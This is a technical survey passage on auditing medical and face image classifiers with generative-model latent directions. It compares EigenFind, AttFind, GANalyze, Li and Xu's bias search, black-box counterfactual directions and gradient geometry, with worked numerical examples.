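AttFind needs two edited images per coordinate for each photograph, or about 3.6 million images for 600 photographs and 3,040 coordinates. Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022), in *CheXplaining in Style*, reduced the number by searching a few eigenvectors instead. They audited three chest X-ray classifiers, each trained to tell healthy patients from patients with one condition: atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) or pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

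The EigenFind procedure encodes each X-ray as a latent code and moves the code 10 units along each eigenvector in both directions. It averages the resulting changes in the classifier's output for each eigenvector, then goes through the eigenvectors from the largest average to the smallest. An X-ray counts as explained once an edit flips its predicted class. The paper describes the eigenvectors as coming from PCA, but the released code, CAMP-eXplain-AI's *Style CheXplain* (2022), computes them from the weights that turn w into style values, which makes them SeFa directions.

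EigenFind computes the averages once and doesn't update them as it removes images. In the example above, its order would be a, b, c. With a limit of three directions, it would still reach c and explain images 3 and 4, but with a limit of two, it would stop at b.

Atad and colleagues compared EigenFind with AttFind on 600 random X-rays per condition. EigenFind explained 94% of the images for atelectasis, 95% for cardiomegaly and 91% for pleural effusion, while AttFind explained 94%, 96% and 94%. EigenFind's search took 5 minutes, compared with 12 hours for AttFind.

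The time saving is impressive, but the similar percentages don't show that the two searches found equally specific attributes. Moving along an eigenvector often changes several features at once, which can make it easier to flip a prediction. Atad and colleagues also trained the generator with the classifier's predicted label as an input, so the result may not hold for directions from an ordinary generator.

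The percentages may also include some reconstruction error. EigenFind compares the edited image with the original X-ray, not with its unedited reconstruction. The error adds the same amount to every eigenvector's average, so it hardly affects the ranking. But if the reconstruction alone flips the prediction, the X-ray can count as explained even when the edit contributes nothing. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

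To check whether the directions made clinical sense, radiologists first listed the main signs and possible secondary findings of each condition. They then looked at ten X-rays that the classifier had classified as healthy, each edited along the three most significant eigenvectors, and recorded which listed features had appeared. Most of the main signs had. Atad and colleagues also found that the classifiers associated disease with age and with pacemakers. Patients with pacemakers have already had heart treatment, so a cardiomegaly classifier that relies on pacemakers might do worse on undiagnosed patients.

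The radiologists' check is useful, but it has no control condition. They didn't rate eigenvectors that the classifier had ranked low, which might have produced some of the same signs. Individual eigenvectors also added several signs at once, so the check doesn't show which of those signs the classifier used.

### Which eigenvectors did EigenFind test?

According to the paper, EigenFind considered the top k = 8 eigenvectors. But the most significant eigenvectors in the radiologists' table include v₁₂, v₁₅, v₁₇ and v₁₈, which a search of the top eight would have missed. The paper does not explain this mismatch.

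If the table is right, ranking directions by variance (or by eigenvalue, for SeFa) is a poor guide to what a classifier uses. The step was 10 units for every eigenvector, which should favour the early ones because they change the style values most, but some later eigenvectors had larger effects on the classifier. An auditor who kept only the first eight would have missed them.

By default, the released code tests 20 eigenvectors and keeps the 8 with the largest effect on the classifier, so k = 8 may be the number kept rather than the number tested. The search times fit this reading. If time is proportional to the number of directions, going from 3,040 coordinates to 20 eigenvectors would cut 12 hours to about 4.7 minutes, whereas 8 eigenvectors would take just under 2 minutes. This is only an inference, though, because the experiments didn't use all of the code's defaults. For example, the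 default step is 5 units, but the experiments used 10.

### When an expert chooses the directions

In AttFind and EigenFind, the classifier ranks the directions and a person interprets the results. In *Concept-based reasoning in medical imaging*, Vats, Pedersen and Mohammed (2023) instead had a doctor choose the directions. They wanted to explain a classifier that labels capsule endoscopy photographs as normal or abnormal. In capsule endoscopy, the patient swallows a small camera that photographs the digestive tract.

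The team trained StyleGAN2 on about 200,000 unlabelled photographs and extracted 512 SeFa directions, as many as W has dimensions. A gastroenterologist with 28 years of experience then looked at images for each direction and picked out the directions relevant to disease. This left five concepts: mild inflammation, severe inflammation, changes in the blood vessels, ulcers and polyps. The team dropped directions that changed the anatomy, debris, intestinal fluid or type of capsule camera.

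When the classifier labels a photograph abnormal, an encoder maps the photograph to a latent vector, and the system reports the concept whose direction is most similar to that vector. The system never measures whether the classifier's output changes along that direction. If one classifier relies on ulcers and another on the type of camera, the system will give the same explanation for both whenever they label the same photograph abnormal.

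The choice of camera is a realistic example. According to a companion paper on the generator, *Evaluating clinical diversity and plausibility of synthetic capsule endoscopic images* (Vats, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023), most of the training photographs came from one model of capsule, but 3,478 came from an Olympus capsule, all from abnormal categories. A classifier trained on the same mixture could learn to treat Olympus photographs as abnormal. Neither paper shows that the audited classifier did this, but once the team had dropped the camera directions, the explanations could no longer reveal it.

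An expert who filters the directions first keeps those they expect a good classifier to use, and is likely to remove an unexpected shortcut. Filtering first saves time, and it makes sense if the aim is to describe photographs in terms that doctors use. For an audit, it is safer to use the classifier to rank the directions first and consult the expert afterwards.

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) followed that order in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. They applied StylEx to eight medical prediction tasks and showed the highest-ranked attributes to a panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers. One classifier predicted low haemoglobin from photographs of the eye. Some of its attributes were medically plausible, such as less prominent blood vessels, but thicker eyeliner also raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin, as well as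 the predicted probability that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a sign of sex. An ophthalmologist choosing directions relevant to anaemia would probably have dropped eyeliner.

The panel couldn't interpret every attribute, so an auditor who works in this order may end up with a direction that clearly affects the classifier but has no name.

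Using a language model to propose attributes can limit the search in a similar way, because the search can't find a cue the model never proposed. In *Explaining in Diffusion*, Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024) asked a vision-language model to propose attributes from a few example images and arranged them in a hierarchy, with "beard" above "goatee", for example. A text-to-image diffusion model then added each attribute to a set of images, and the classifier scored the results. The auditor doesn't have to name directions, and they report a wider range of attributes than StylEx found.

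The search also skips part of the hierarchy, because at each level it keeps only a fixed number of high-scoring attributes and tests more specific versions of those. If adding beards in general barely changes the classifier's score, the search may never test goatees.

### Step size

The step has to be long enough to change the attribute visibly but short enough to keep the image realistic. Studies set it in different ways:

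- **By a fixed distance.** EigenFind moves every code 10 units, although the suitable distance can differ between directions, as it did for GANSpace's components.
- **By standard deviations.** Lang and colleagues moved each style coordinate up and down by 4 standard deviations. If a coordinate is normally distributed, only about 1 in 16,000 values lies that far from the mean.
- **By the observed range.** The version of AttFind in *Style CheXplain* finds the lowest and highest value of each coordinate in a sample of images, then moves each image towards one of them. An image already near the maximum hardly changes when the coordinate goes up. By default, however, the code multiplies the distance by 2.5 and so goes well past the observed limits.

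With a very long step, a high score may mean only that the classifier responds unpredictably to strange images. Lang and colleagues saw this problem in the first two layers of their generator, whose coordinates often caused coarse and unrealistic changes. They excluded all 2,048 coordinates in those layers, leaving 3,904 of the original 5,952. This probably removed many unreliable results, but it also ruled out finding any real cue that only those layers control.

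Vats and colleagues found that steps of 2 units, over a range from 0 to 50, suited most directions in the traversals that doctors viewed. Smaller steps gave almost identical images, while larger ones could skip subtle abnormalities. Scoring with a single long step may likewise skip the point where the classifier's output changes. Scoring several steps avoids this, for example with total variation, the average absolute change in the output between neighbouring steps.

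### Logits, probabilities and averages

The choice between logits and probabilities can reverse a ranking because the probability curve flattens at both ends. Measured in logits, an edit that raises one image's logit from −6 to −3 has three times the effect of an edit that raises another's from −0.5 to 0.5. But the first edit raises the probability by 4.5 percentage points, while the second raises it by 24.5.

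Logits are therefore better for detecting whether the classifier responds to an attribute at all, and probabilities are better for finding attributes that change decisions. *Explaining in Style* uses logits, whereas Bourou and colleagues use probabilities. The EigenFind paper describes a logit score, but the released script always ranks by probability because the command-line option for using probabilities is on by default and can't be turned off.

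A mean also doesn't show how many images an edit affects. If adding eyeglasses raises the logit by 4 in a tenth of the images and does nothing in the rest, its mean effect is 0.4. A slight change in lighting that raises every image's logit by 0.5 ranks higher, although it may never change a decision. Lang and colleagues counted the share of images whose predicted probability changed by more than 0.15. They kept a coordinate if this share exceeded roughly 10% in both classes or 20% in one, provided that its effect had a consistent direction. This score can find attributes that matter only to a minority of images, if that minority is large enough to meet the threshold.

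### How many attributes to keep

Lang and colleagues adjusted the 10% limit by hand for each classifier until about ten attributes remained. Ten is a manageable number for a panel to discuss, but it is weak evidence of how many attributes the classifier uses. In *Explaining in Style*, ten attributes were too few for a cat-versus-dog classifier, and it took 40 to flip the prediction for 94% of the images.

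A longer list of candidates also makes chance results more likely. Suppose an auditor tests 3,040 coordinates in both directions on 100 images, and none has a real average effect. If the logit changes have a standard deviation of 1 across images and the tests are independent, the largest of the 6,080 average changes will still be about 0.37. The auditor can guard against this by measuring the selected attributes again on new images.

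The attributes that matter most on average may not explain a particular decision. When van de Geijn and colleagues ranked attributes for a single face, eyeglasses and white hair came first, followed by neck coverage, a receding hairline and shiny white hair. Eyebrow thickness, which ranked second across all 250 faces, was not in the top five for this face.

*Explaining in Style* offers two ways to explain a classifier's prediction for a single image. Independent selection tests each attribute separately and returns those with the largest effects. Subset selection changes the most influential attribute, keeps that change, and then repeatedly adds the attribute that most increases the combined effect until the prediction flips. In one example, three edits to a leaf each had a small effect on the predicted probability of "healthy" but together flipped the prediction.

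Subset selection can still miss cues that affect the classifier only in combination, such as grey hair and wrinkles, because neither has an effect alone that would get it selected first. Finding them would require testing coordinates in pairs, and 3,040 coordinates form about 4.6 million pairs to test per image, before trying both directions for each coordinate.

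## Optimising a direction to change the classifier's output

Testing latent coordinates one at a time, or in pairs, uses most of the computation on edits that hardly affect the classifier. If the auditor can compute gradients through both the generator and the classifier, one calculation gives the effect of a small change in each coordinate. An optimiser can then use these effects to build a direction, without a list of candidate directions.

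### The latent gradient

Let f(x) be the audited classifier's logit for an image x = G(w). Moving the code by a small amount α along n changes the image by roughly αJn. Here J is the generator's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every pixel value with respect to every latent number. By the chain rule, the logit changes by roughly

α(∇f)ᵀJn = αgᵀn, where g = Jᵀ∇f.

The vector g is the latent gradient, and each entry is the slope of the logit along one latent coordinate. For a 1024 × 1024 colour image and a 512-dimensional W, J would have about 1.6 billion entries. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes g without constructing J.

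Among directions n of length 1, gᵀn is largest for n = g/‖g‖. Suppose one coordinate only adds eyeglasses and raises the "old" logit by 3 per unit, while another only turns the hair grey and raises it by 4. Then g = (3, 4), the steepest direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the logit rises by 5 per unit along it. Moving in that direction both adds eyeglasses and greys the hair, so following the gradient can mix attributes even when the generator has a separate coordinate for each.

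The factor Jᵀ matters because following ∇f alone changes pixels individually, which tends to produce adversarial noise. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, avoid this by attacking the image's latent representation instead of its pixels. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes any pixel change that a small move of the latent code can't produce, but a generator may still be able to produce faint textures that fool the classifier.

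### One path per image or one direction for all

The latent gradient differs between images and changes as the code moves. A per-image method computes it for one photograph and moves that photograph's code along it. Latent Shift, which Bender and Morik list among the early counterfactual methods, computes the gradient once and moves the code in a straight line, while other methods recompute the gradient after each step. Either way, the edit may add eyeglasses to one face and grey hair to the next, so the auditor has to look for a pattern across many edits.

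A shared direction applies the same vector to every image. A small step α along the unit vector n changes the logit by αḡᵀn on average, where ḡ is the average latent gradient, so the best shared direction is ḡ/‖ḡ‖. Averaging can hide an attribute. If half the faces have the gradient (3, 4) and the other half (3, −4), the average is (3, 0). The second attribute has the larger effect on every face, but its effects cancel in the average because it raises the logit for half the faces and lowers it for the rest.

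The gradient also predicts the change in the classifier's output only for small steps. Most searches for a shared direction therefore generate images at the intended step sizes and optimise the change in output directly.

### GANalyze

Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, wanted to see what makes a photograph memorable. They used MemNet, a network that predicts how well people will remember an image, and searched BigGAN's latent space for one vector θ that changes MemNet's score A by a chosen amount. Training minimises

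E[(A(G(z + αθ)) − A(G(z)) − α)²].

α sets both the step size along θ and the intended change in the score, so training has to find a suitable length for θ as well as its direction. Training used 400,000 random codes, with α between −0.5 and 0.5. Each code had a random ImageNet category that the edit left unchanged, so the edit couldn't make an image of a dog more memorable by turning the dog into a person.

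On the test images, MemNet's score rose by 0.68 per unit of α, less than the intended 1. As the score rose, objects grew larger, moved towards the centre and became rounder or squarer, while colours became brighter and often redder. Some backgrounds became plainer, and dogs' eyes sometimes became more expressive.

Training produces this mixture because every update moves θ along a latent gradient. The derivative of A(G(z + αθ)) with respect to θ is α times the latent gradient at the edited code. In the example with eyeglasses and grey hair, all updates are multiples of (3, 4). If θ starts near zero, it ends near (0.12, 0.16), which raises the score by 0.12 × 3 + 0.16 × 4 = 1 per unit. The vector (0.33, 0) would reduce the loss just as well by adding only eyeglasses, but no update moves θ in that direction.

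To isolate the effect of object size, Goetschalckx and colleagues trained another direction only to enlarge the object. They then tested both directions in a game where people had to recognise repeated images. Over step ranges chosen to give similar changes in size, the regression slopes imply that the memorability direction raised the log-odds of recognition by about 0.77 and the size direction by about 0.18. Size may therefore account for roughly a quarter of the effect, although the team matched the ranges only by eye. An auditor can do the same with a classifier in place of the participants, by choosing one attribute that changes in the traversal, building a direction for it alone and measuring the logit again.

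### Several directions for the same score

A single direction shows only one way to change the score. *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties* (Kocasari, Bag and colleagues, 2022) learns k directions at once. Each has its own GANalyze loss, and training penalises cosine similarity between the edited codes so that the directions differ. A small network computes each direction from the latent code, so the directions also vary between images, as in LatentCLR's more flexible version.

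With three directions, the edits raised memorability scores by similar amounts but produced different background colours and object positions. Scores rose by an average of 0.08 with three or five directions and 0.02 with ten.

Geometry may explain part of this drop. The average cosine between k vectors can't be lower than −1/(k − 1), and vectors of equal length that reach this limit add up to zero. To first order, such vectors can't all raise the score, because the changes they produce, gᵀn₁, gᵀn₂ and so on, also add up to zero. For ten directions the limit is −0.11, and Kocasari and colleagues report an average cosine of about −0.1. The penalty had therefore spread the directions almost as far apart as possible, which leaves little room for all of them to raise the score.

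An auditor also needs to know whether each direction changes a different attribute, which the penalty doesn't ensure. Two perpendicular directions can both add eyeglasses if, for instance, one also greys the hair and the other darkens it. Each direction also has to produce the full change α by itself, so an attribute with a small effect on the score will tend to appear only in combination with stronger ones.

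### Li and Xu's total variation loss

Li and Xu, in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, adapted this kind of search to find biases. Like InterFaceGAN, they represent an attribute by a flat boundary, or hyperplane, in latent space, but they find the boundary from the classifier's output instead of from labelled examples. The hyperplane consists of all codes z for which bᵀz + o = 0. The vector b is perpendicular to it, and the offset o sets its position. The optimiser starts with random values and repeats these steps:

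1. Draw a code z and project it onto the hyperplane: z₀ = z − [(bᵀz + o)/‖b‖²] b.
2. Generate a traversal of N images from the codes z₀ + αᵢb/‖b‖, where α₁ to α_N are evenly spaced.
3. Run the audited classifier on the images to get the probabilities p₁ to p_N.
4. Compute the total variation loss,

 L_V = −log [ (1/(N − 1)) Σᵢ |pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ| ].

5. Adjust b and o to lower this loss plus a penalty, while the generator and the classifier stay fixed.

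The projection puts every traversal's midpoint on the boundary, so each traversal runs from one value of the attribute to the other. For faces, Li and Xu ran 1,000 iterations, each with one traversal of six images at steps from −3 to 3. Their search therefore needs 6,000 generated images, while GANalyze needs 800,000, an edited and an unedited image for each of its 400,000 codes.

Taking absolute values prevents the cancellation described earlier. With the gradients (3, 4) and (3, −4), moving one unit along the second coordinate raises the logit by 4 on some faces and lowers it by 4 on others. The average absolute change is 4, compared with 3 for the first coordinate, so a search based on absolute changes picks the attribute that cancels out in the average gradient.

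However, because the loss uses absolute changes, it also favours directions along which the probability changes erratically. If the probability rises steadily from 0 to 1 over six images, the average change between neighbours is 0.2. If it jumps back and forth between 0 and 1, the average is 1, and the loss is lower. AttFind discards a coordinate when steps in both directions raise the score, but the total variation loss has no such check. The auditor should plot the probabilities along the traversal before naming the attribute.

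Using probabilities also weakens the signal from images the classifier is sure about, since their probabilities hardly change. Taking the logarithm partly compensates by dividing the gradient by the current total variation, so a random starting direction with almost no effect can still receive a useful update.

### Keeping the search away from the target attribute

Without the penalty, the search can return a useless answer. The output of a gender classifier changes most when perceived gender changes, so a direction that changes gender gives a very low total variation loss. Li and Xu call this the trivial solution. A bias the auditor already knows about can dominate the search in the same way.

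To prevent this, they first use labelled examples to find a vector t for the target attribute and vectors k₁, k₂ and so on for the known biases. They then minimise L_V + λL⊥, where

L⊥ = bᵀt + Σⱼ bᵀkⱼ.

The penalty is meant to make b perpendicular to all the other vectors, but minimising the printed formula pushes b towards −t, because the inner product bᵀt is zero when the vectors are perpendicular and negative when they point in opposite directions. A traversal along −t changes gender in the reverse order but has the same total variation as one along t, so the printed penalty would encourage the trivial solution. Making b longer would also lower the penalty without limit, since scaling b and o together leaves the hyperplane and L_V unchanged.

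Penalising the absolute cosine, |bᵀt|/(‖b‖‖t‖), would solve both problems. Li and Xu's implementation probably does something similar, because in one of their experiments adding the penalty reduced the absolute cosine from 0.27 to 0.10, whereas the printed formula should have increased it.

Even a correct penalty can distort the result when the bias is related to the target. Suppose the directions for hair length and gender have a cosine of 0.6. Any direction perpendicular to gender then has a cosine of at most 0.8 with hair length, so a search restricted to perpendicular directions can't return the hair-length direction. Li and Xu use a penalty instead of a strict constraint partly for this reason, and they found the strict version hard to optimise.

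The search needs labels for the target attribute but not for the bias it is meant to find. For objects and scenes, Li and Xu avoided needing these labels by using generators trained on a single category. A generator that produces only cats can't turn a cat into something else, so the search doesn't need the penalty.

Each run returns one direction. To look for another bias, the auditor adds that direction to the known biases and runs the search again. When Li and Xu listed age, eyeglasses, pose and smile as known for a gender classifier, the search found lighting and baldness. Repeating the search depends on the earlier directions being accurate. If the direction for eyeglasses is poor, it may exclude something else, and the search may find eyeglasses again.

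### Searching without gradients

All the searches above need gradients from the audited classifier, which aren't available if it runs behind an online service. Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, need only its outputs. They use a diffusion autoencoder and begin with a single source image:

1. Encode the image as a semantic code of 512 numbers and a noise code, and keep the noise code fixed.
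2. Add random changes to the semantic code, within a ball of fixed radius, and generate an image from each changed code.
3. Record the classifier's score for each image, along with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different the image looks from the source.
4. Train a proxy, a small five-layer network, to predict both numbers from the semantic code.
5. Compute the gradient and the second derivatives of the proxy at the source code.

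The method minimises the classifier's score for the current class plus λ times the LPIPS distance. The g-direction is the negative gradient of the proxy's estimate, and following it should lower the score quickly without changing the picture too much. The h-directions give other ways to change the prediction. They are the mutually perpendicular eigenvectors of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), ranked by the size of their eigenvalues.

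An h-direction can rank highly because it has a strong visual effect, as well as because it matters to the classifier. The LPIPS distance is smallest at the source image, so its gradient there should be close to zero, but its second derivatives can be large along directions that change the picture quickly.

To edit a new image, Sobieski and Biecek try 128 step sizes along a direction and keep the one with the lowest combined loss. The table gives the resulting flip rates in per cent. The last column gives the rate when they try all the remaining h-directions on each image and keep the best edit.

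| Images | Classifier's task | g-direction | Best h-direction | Other h-directions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | Age | 96.0 | 94.4 | 85.2 |
| CelebA-HQ | Smile | 97.5 | 91.4 | 94.1 |
| CelebA | Age | 96.0 | 91.2 | 84.3 |
| CelebA | Smile | 97.2 | 95.1 | 96.3 |
| Chest X-rays | Pleural effusion | 91.1 | 86.3 | 66.6 |
| Chest X-rays | Lung opacity | 91.4 | 81.2 | 62.7 |
| Chest X-rays | Support devices | 89.4 | 78.7 | 64.7 |
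| Chest X-rays | Lung lesion | 74.7 | 55.2 | 52.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Atelectasis | 78.3 | 99.2 | 43.1 |

A direction computed from one face can flip the classifier's prediction for 96% of a dataset. For atelectasis, an h-direction did far better than the g-direction, so an auditor who tested only the gradient would have missed it. But these rates depend on choosing a step size for each image, and a single fixed step would probably flip fewer predictions.

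A high flip rate also doesn't identify an attribute. Sobieski and Biecek found it hard to name one thing that the g-direction for age changed in every face. It altered the skin and mouth of one woman, but mainly the upper lip of two men. When they repeated the search from five source images, the flip rate stayed at about 96%, but the directions had visibly different effects on the eyes and chin. Evidently, several mixtures of age cues can flip the same classifier, and the flip rate is no basis for choosing among them.

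The method also works with GANs, though less well. With StyleGAN-XL, a later version of StyleGAN, the g-direction flipped 76% of age predictions and 92% of smile predictions. Bourou and colleagues later compared DiffEx with the method.

### Guided edits since 2025

Much of the recent work edits each image separately. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow-matching model, which turns noise into an image by following a velocity v through latent space. At each of 20 steps, it decodes an estimate of the final image and backpropagates from the classifier to the latent code. This gives a vector u that makes the desired class more likely. The vector is again the latent gradient, but computed with a different generator.

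The classifier's vector can partly oppose the velocity that keeps the image realistic. Zeng and colleagues therefore split u into a part u∥ parallel to v and a part u⊥ perpendicular to it, and use

u⊥ + (1 − β)u∥,

where β is −cos(u, v)/0.5, limited to values between 0 and 1. If the cosine is −0.25, half of the opposing part remains. At −0.5 or below, none does. The method flipped 99.6% of smile predictions and 100% of age predictions on CelebA-HQ.

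The method also uses a heatmap to pick out the most relevant pixels, 5% of the image for smiles and 12% for age, and allows edits only in and around the largest connected area of these pixels. This protects the background, but it would prevent an auditor from discovering that the classifier relies on the background or on overall lighting.

*LeapFactual* (2025) criticises optimisation-based methods for needing a differentiable loss, struggling when gradients shrink inside the generator or classifier, and typically stopping just past the classifier's learned boundary without reaching the true one. Stopping there matters less in an audit, because the auditor wants to examine the learned boundary. But an edit that barely crosses it may be too slight for a person to describe.

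After editing individual images, the auditor still has to find what the edits have in common. Goldwasser and Hooker measure how much each edit changes a set of described attributes, then combine the results into a ranking of those attributes for the whole classifier. The ranking can only include attributes that someone has already described.

Bender and Morik replace the gradient search with a formula. They approximate the classifier by a linear function wᵀz of a foundation model's embedding z, where w now stands for the weights of that function. To flip the prediction along a given component v, they add

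δ = −(2wᵀz / wᵀv) v.

Substituting gives wᵀ(z + δ) = wᵀz − 2wᵀz = −wᵀz, so the approximate score changes sign exactly. The formula works for any component with wᵀv ≠ 0, even one that barely affects the score. If wᵀz = 2, a component with wᵀv = 0.5 needs a step of 8, while one with wᵀv = 0.02 needs a step of 200 and will probably produce a strange image. The size of the step is therefore more informative than the sign change.

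Bender and Morik also use a stricter flip rate, which counts an edit only if it changes the output of both the audited classifier and a separately trained copy. An adversarial edit that exploits one network's exact weights is unlikely to change both. On a classifier of blond hair, their method scored 42%. DiME and ACE, two gradient-based diffusion methods, scored 20% and 26.5%, although both flip at least 95% of smile and age predictions by the ordinary measure. The tasks and classifiers differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many ordinary flips are adversarial. Gradient-based methods can still score well on the stricter measure. SCE, which first smooths the classifier's gradients, scored 92%, but it takes about 50 seconds per image, while Bender and Morik's method produces 12 images per second.

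### What each method needs

Which method to use depends first on whether the auditor has access to gradients, and then on which labels are available. The table leaves out the labels used to train the audited classifier.

| Method | Access to the classifier | Attribute labels | Result | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goetschalckx and colleagues | Gradients | None | One shared vector | 400,000 codes |
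| Kocasari and colleagues | Gradients | None | Several directions, computed for each code | 200,000 iterations |
| Li and Xu | Gradients | Target attribute and known biases | One shared vector per run | 1,000 iterations for faces |
| Sobieski and Biecek | Outputs only | None | One g-direction and several h-directions | About 8,000 queries, then 128 per image and direction |
| Zeng and colleagues | Gradients | None | One edit per image | 20 steps per image |
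| Bender and Morik | Outputs only | None, if the components are unsupervised | One edit per component and image | One linear fit, then a formula |

Counting only queries understates the computation needed for the black-box search, because each query requires a new image, and Sobieski and Biecek run the diffusion network 250 times to generate one. Training the proxy on 8,000 images therefore takes about 2 million passes through that network. They came close to the final loss with only 1,024 images, so an auditor with limited computing power can start with that many.

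An auditor should run a search more than once if it starts from a random vector or a single source image. Li and Xu tried three random starting points for faces, and Sobieski and Biecek tried five source images. To compare two runs, the auditor can compute the absolute cosine between their directions. The sign doesn't matter because a traversal can run either way. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035, so a value of 0.3 is far above chance. Two directions with that value may still change quite different things in the image, so a person should look at both traversals.

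## Why the two searches can return different attributes

Two auditors using the same generator, classifier and faces can report different attributes if one scores existing directions and the other optimises a new one. Unsupervised methods favour directions that change the image a lot, while classifier-guided search favours ones that change the classifier's output a lot.

### Image change and logit change

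A small step α along a unit vector n changes the image by roughly αJn and the logit by roughly αgᵀn, where J is the generator's Jacobian and g the latent gradient. The squared size of the image change is

α²‖Jn‖² = α²nᵀMn, where M = JᵀJ.

The unsupervised search looks for the direction n with the largest nᵀMn, and M depends only on the generator. The classifier-guided search uses gᵀn, and g depends on the classifier as well as the generator. The direction that the unsupervised search ranks first can therefore have a gᵀn of zero.

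SeFa maximises an expression of the same form, with the weights A in place of J. *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (Wang and Ponce, 2021) reports that the top directions of both SeFa and GANSpace roughly match the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. Wang and Ponce measured image change with LPIPS instead of raw pixels. In the GANs they tested, the eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude, so a few directions produced most of the change. When they showed traversals to 185 people, 93.5% reported a change along the top ten eigenvectors but only 48.5% along the bottom ten, although the steps along the bottom ten were 5 to 10 times longer.

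The ranking by image change was also fairly stable across the latent space. In the W spaces of StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, the logarithmic rates of change at two random codes correlated at 0.87 to 0.89 on average. An unsupervised list therefore depends little on which faces the auditor starts from, whereas g can differ from face to face.

### An invented example with three axes

Suppose a generator has only three latent axes, which control lighting, pose and a small mark on the skin. The numbers below are invented. M is diagonal, with entries 9, 4 and 0.25, and g = (0.3, 0, 1.2). The last two columns describe a step along the guided direction.

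| Axis | Squared image change per unit | Logit change per unit | Share of the logit gain | Share of the squared image change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 9 | 0.3 | 6% | 69% |
| Pose | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Small mark | 0.25 | 1.2 | 94% | 31% |

An auditor who keeps only the top two eigenvectors of M gets lighting and pose. Scoring them with the classifier gives 0.3 and 0, so the classifier appears to respond weakly to lighting and to nothing else. If the auditor scores all three axes, the mark comes first with 1.2. The scoring works in both cases, but an auditor who keeps only two axes discards the mark, the attribute that matters most to the classifier, before scoring.

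Classifier-guided search returns g/‖g‖ = (0.243, 0, 0.970), which is almost entirely the mark. But lighting changes the image so much more per unit that it accounts for 69% of the squared image change, so a person looking at the traversal may say that the classifier uses lighting.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) observed this kind of mistake in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*. They trained a classifier on pictures of abstract animals in which the background colour was unrelated to the class. They then moved each picture's features along the classifier's weight vector and turned the result back into an image. This changed the background by only 0.045 on average, compared with 0.662 for the position of the legs. Even so, only 79.0% of participants who saw these edits correctly called the background irrelevant, compared with 95.8% of those who saw a plain grid of pictures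 sorted by logit. Of the 21 people who mentioned the background change, 12 thought it was relevant.

The same experiment suggests that two guided searches can also return different attributes. When Sixt and colleagues changed one property at a time, rotating the animal shifted the logit by a median of 0.669 and changing the shape of its blocks shifted it by 0.577. But rotation raised the logit about as often as it lowered it, while the effect of shape was more consistent. A search that rewards absolute changes, such as Li and Xu's, might therefore return rotation, while one that rewards an average rise in the logit would be more likely to return shape.

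### Dividing by the image change

To avoid the lighting problem, the auditor can look for the largest logit change per unit of image change. This means minimising nᵀMn while holding gᵀn fixed. Setting the gradient of nᵀMn − λgᵀn to zero gives 2Mn = λg, so

n ∝ M⁻¹g.

In the example, M⁻¹g = (0.033, 0, 4.8), and the mark now supplies 99.8% of both the logit gain and the squared image change. Whenever M is diagonal, each axis contributes gᵢ²/Mᵢᵢ to both, so each attribute's share of the squared image change equals its share of the logit gain.

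Another weakness of the plain gradient is that it depends on the units of the latent coordinates. Suppose the lighting coordinate were rescaled so that one unit had ten times the effect. Then g would be (3, 0, 1.2), and lighting would supply 86% of the logit gain along the guided direction instead of 6%, even though the available images and the classifier were unchanged. M⁻¹g would still describe the same edit, because the entry of M for lighting would rise from 9 to 900.

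Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, take steps along M⁻¹g partly for this reason. Their M has an extra term that grows where the generator is uncertain, which keeps the path close to the training data. An ordinary GAN has no such uncertainty estimate. After 100 steps on census records, their method flipped 96% of a classifier's income predictions, compared with 99% for plain gradient descent, but changed the records less than half as much in total. They didn't test images, where very small changes are a bigger problem.

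A fourth invented axis shows why. It is a faint texture with a squared image change of 0.0001 per unit and a logit change of 0.2 per unit. The texture accounts for only 2.5% of the logit gain along the plain gradient. It accounts for 99% along M⁻¹g, because raising the logit by 1 takes an image change of 0.05 with the texture and 0.42 with the mark. The search along M⁻¹g therefore finds an edit that raises the logit efficiently but is invisible to people.

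This is close to an adversarial attack. The image change that M⁻¹g produces is

J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇f,

which is the pixel gradient ∇f projected onto the changes the generator can draw. If the generator could draw any pattern of pixels, the result would be ∇f itself, the direction that simple adversarial attacks are built on. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) notes the same problem with the usual definition of a counterfactual as the smallest change that flips the prediction, since adversarial images often meet it.

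A compromise is to use (M + εI)⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.1, the mark accounts for 91% of the logit gain and almost all of the image change, even with the texture axis present. A value near zero gives nearly M⁻¹g, and a very large one gives nearly the same direction as the plain gradient. By choosing ε, the auditor decides how small a change is still worth finding.

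Restricting the search to images the generator can draw helps. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that attacks restricted this way often made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten character. But Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that a search can also exploit local quirks in a classifier's output among realistic images. On celebrity photographs with an added copyright tag, only 12.4% of DiME's successful edits also flipped the prediction of a separately trained copy of the classifier.

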